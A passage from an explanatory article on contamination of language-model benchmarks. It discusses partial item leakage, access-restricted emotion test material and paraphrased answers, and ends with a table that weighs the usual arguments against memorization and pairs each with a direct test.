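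(0.533 − 0.425) ÷ (1 − 0.425) ≈ 0.19.

A model may also have seen only some of a test's items, or seen items without their answers. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that finds exact matches in very large text collections. Most of the contaminated benchmark items it found appeared with the exact question and answer, but some had the answer only in ordinary prose and others had no answer at all. If a tenth of a test's items leak and a model recalls all of those answers, a score of 60% rises to 64%, so an imperfect score rules out only near-total memorization.

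Piterman and colleagues' best argument is that the EU-Emotion material is not freely available. Researchers must request it and may not redistribute it, so a web crawl is unlikely to have collected it. A secondary copy would expose a test item only if it paired the clip or recording, or at least images from the clip, with the correct emotion. The access restrictions probably kept most of this test out of the training data.

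A paywall protects written material much less. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that paraphrases and records of discussions can still point to the answer.

The table ranks the arguments from most to least informative and includes the weaker-model argument for comparison. The weights are judgments about each argument as researchers usually make it.

| Argument | Weight as evidence | Direct test |
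|---|---|---|
| The source is restricted | Moderate for video and sound, low for text that others have summarized | Search the training data for the items and for retellings of them |
| The errors do not fit memorization | Moderate against recitation of particular facts, low against recall of short answers | Withhold or alter the evidence and see whether the model still gives the published facts |
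| Models with different cutoffs score alike | Low with small samples and no control | Test both models on items from between their cutoffs and from after both |
| The model cannot recite or name the test | Low, unless the task is to reproduce text | Alter the items so that stored answers become wrong, and make similar changes to new items |
| The test uses many prompt formats | Very low if the question and facts stay the same | Ask the questions without the tables, or change the facts in the tables |
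| A weaker model scores lower | Very low | Measure recall in each model by comparing seen and unseen items |
| The score is imperfect | Very low, because it excludes only near-total memorization | Compare the model's scores on seen and unseen items of equal difficulty |
| Different models give varied answers | None | Sample many answers from one model to both seen and unseen items |
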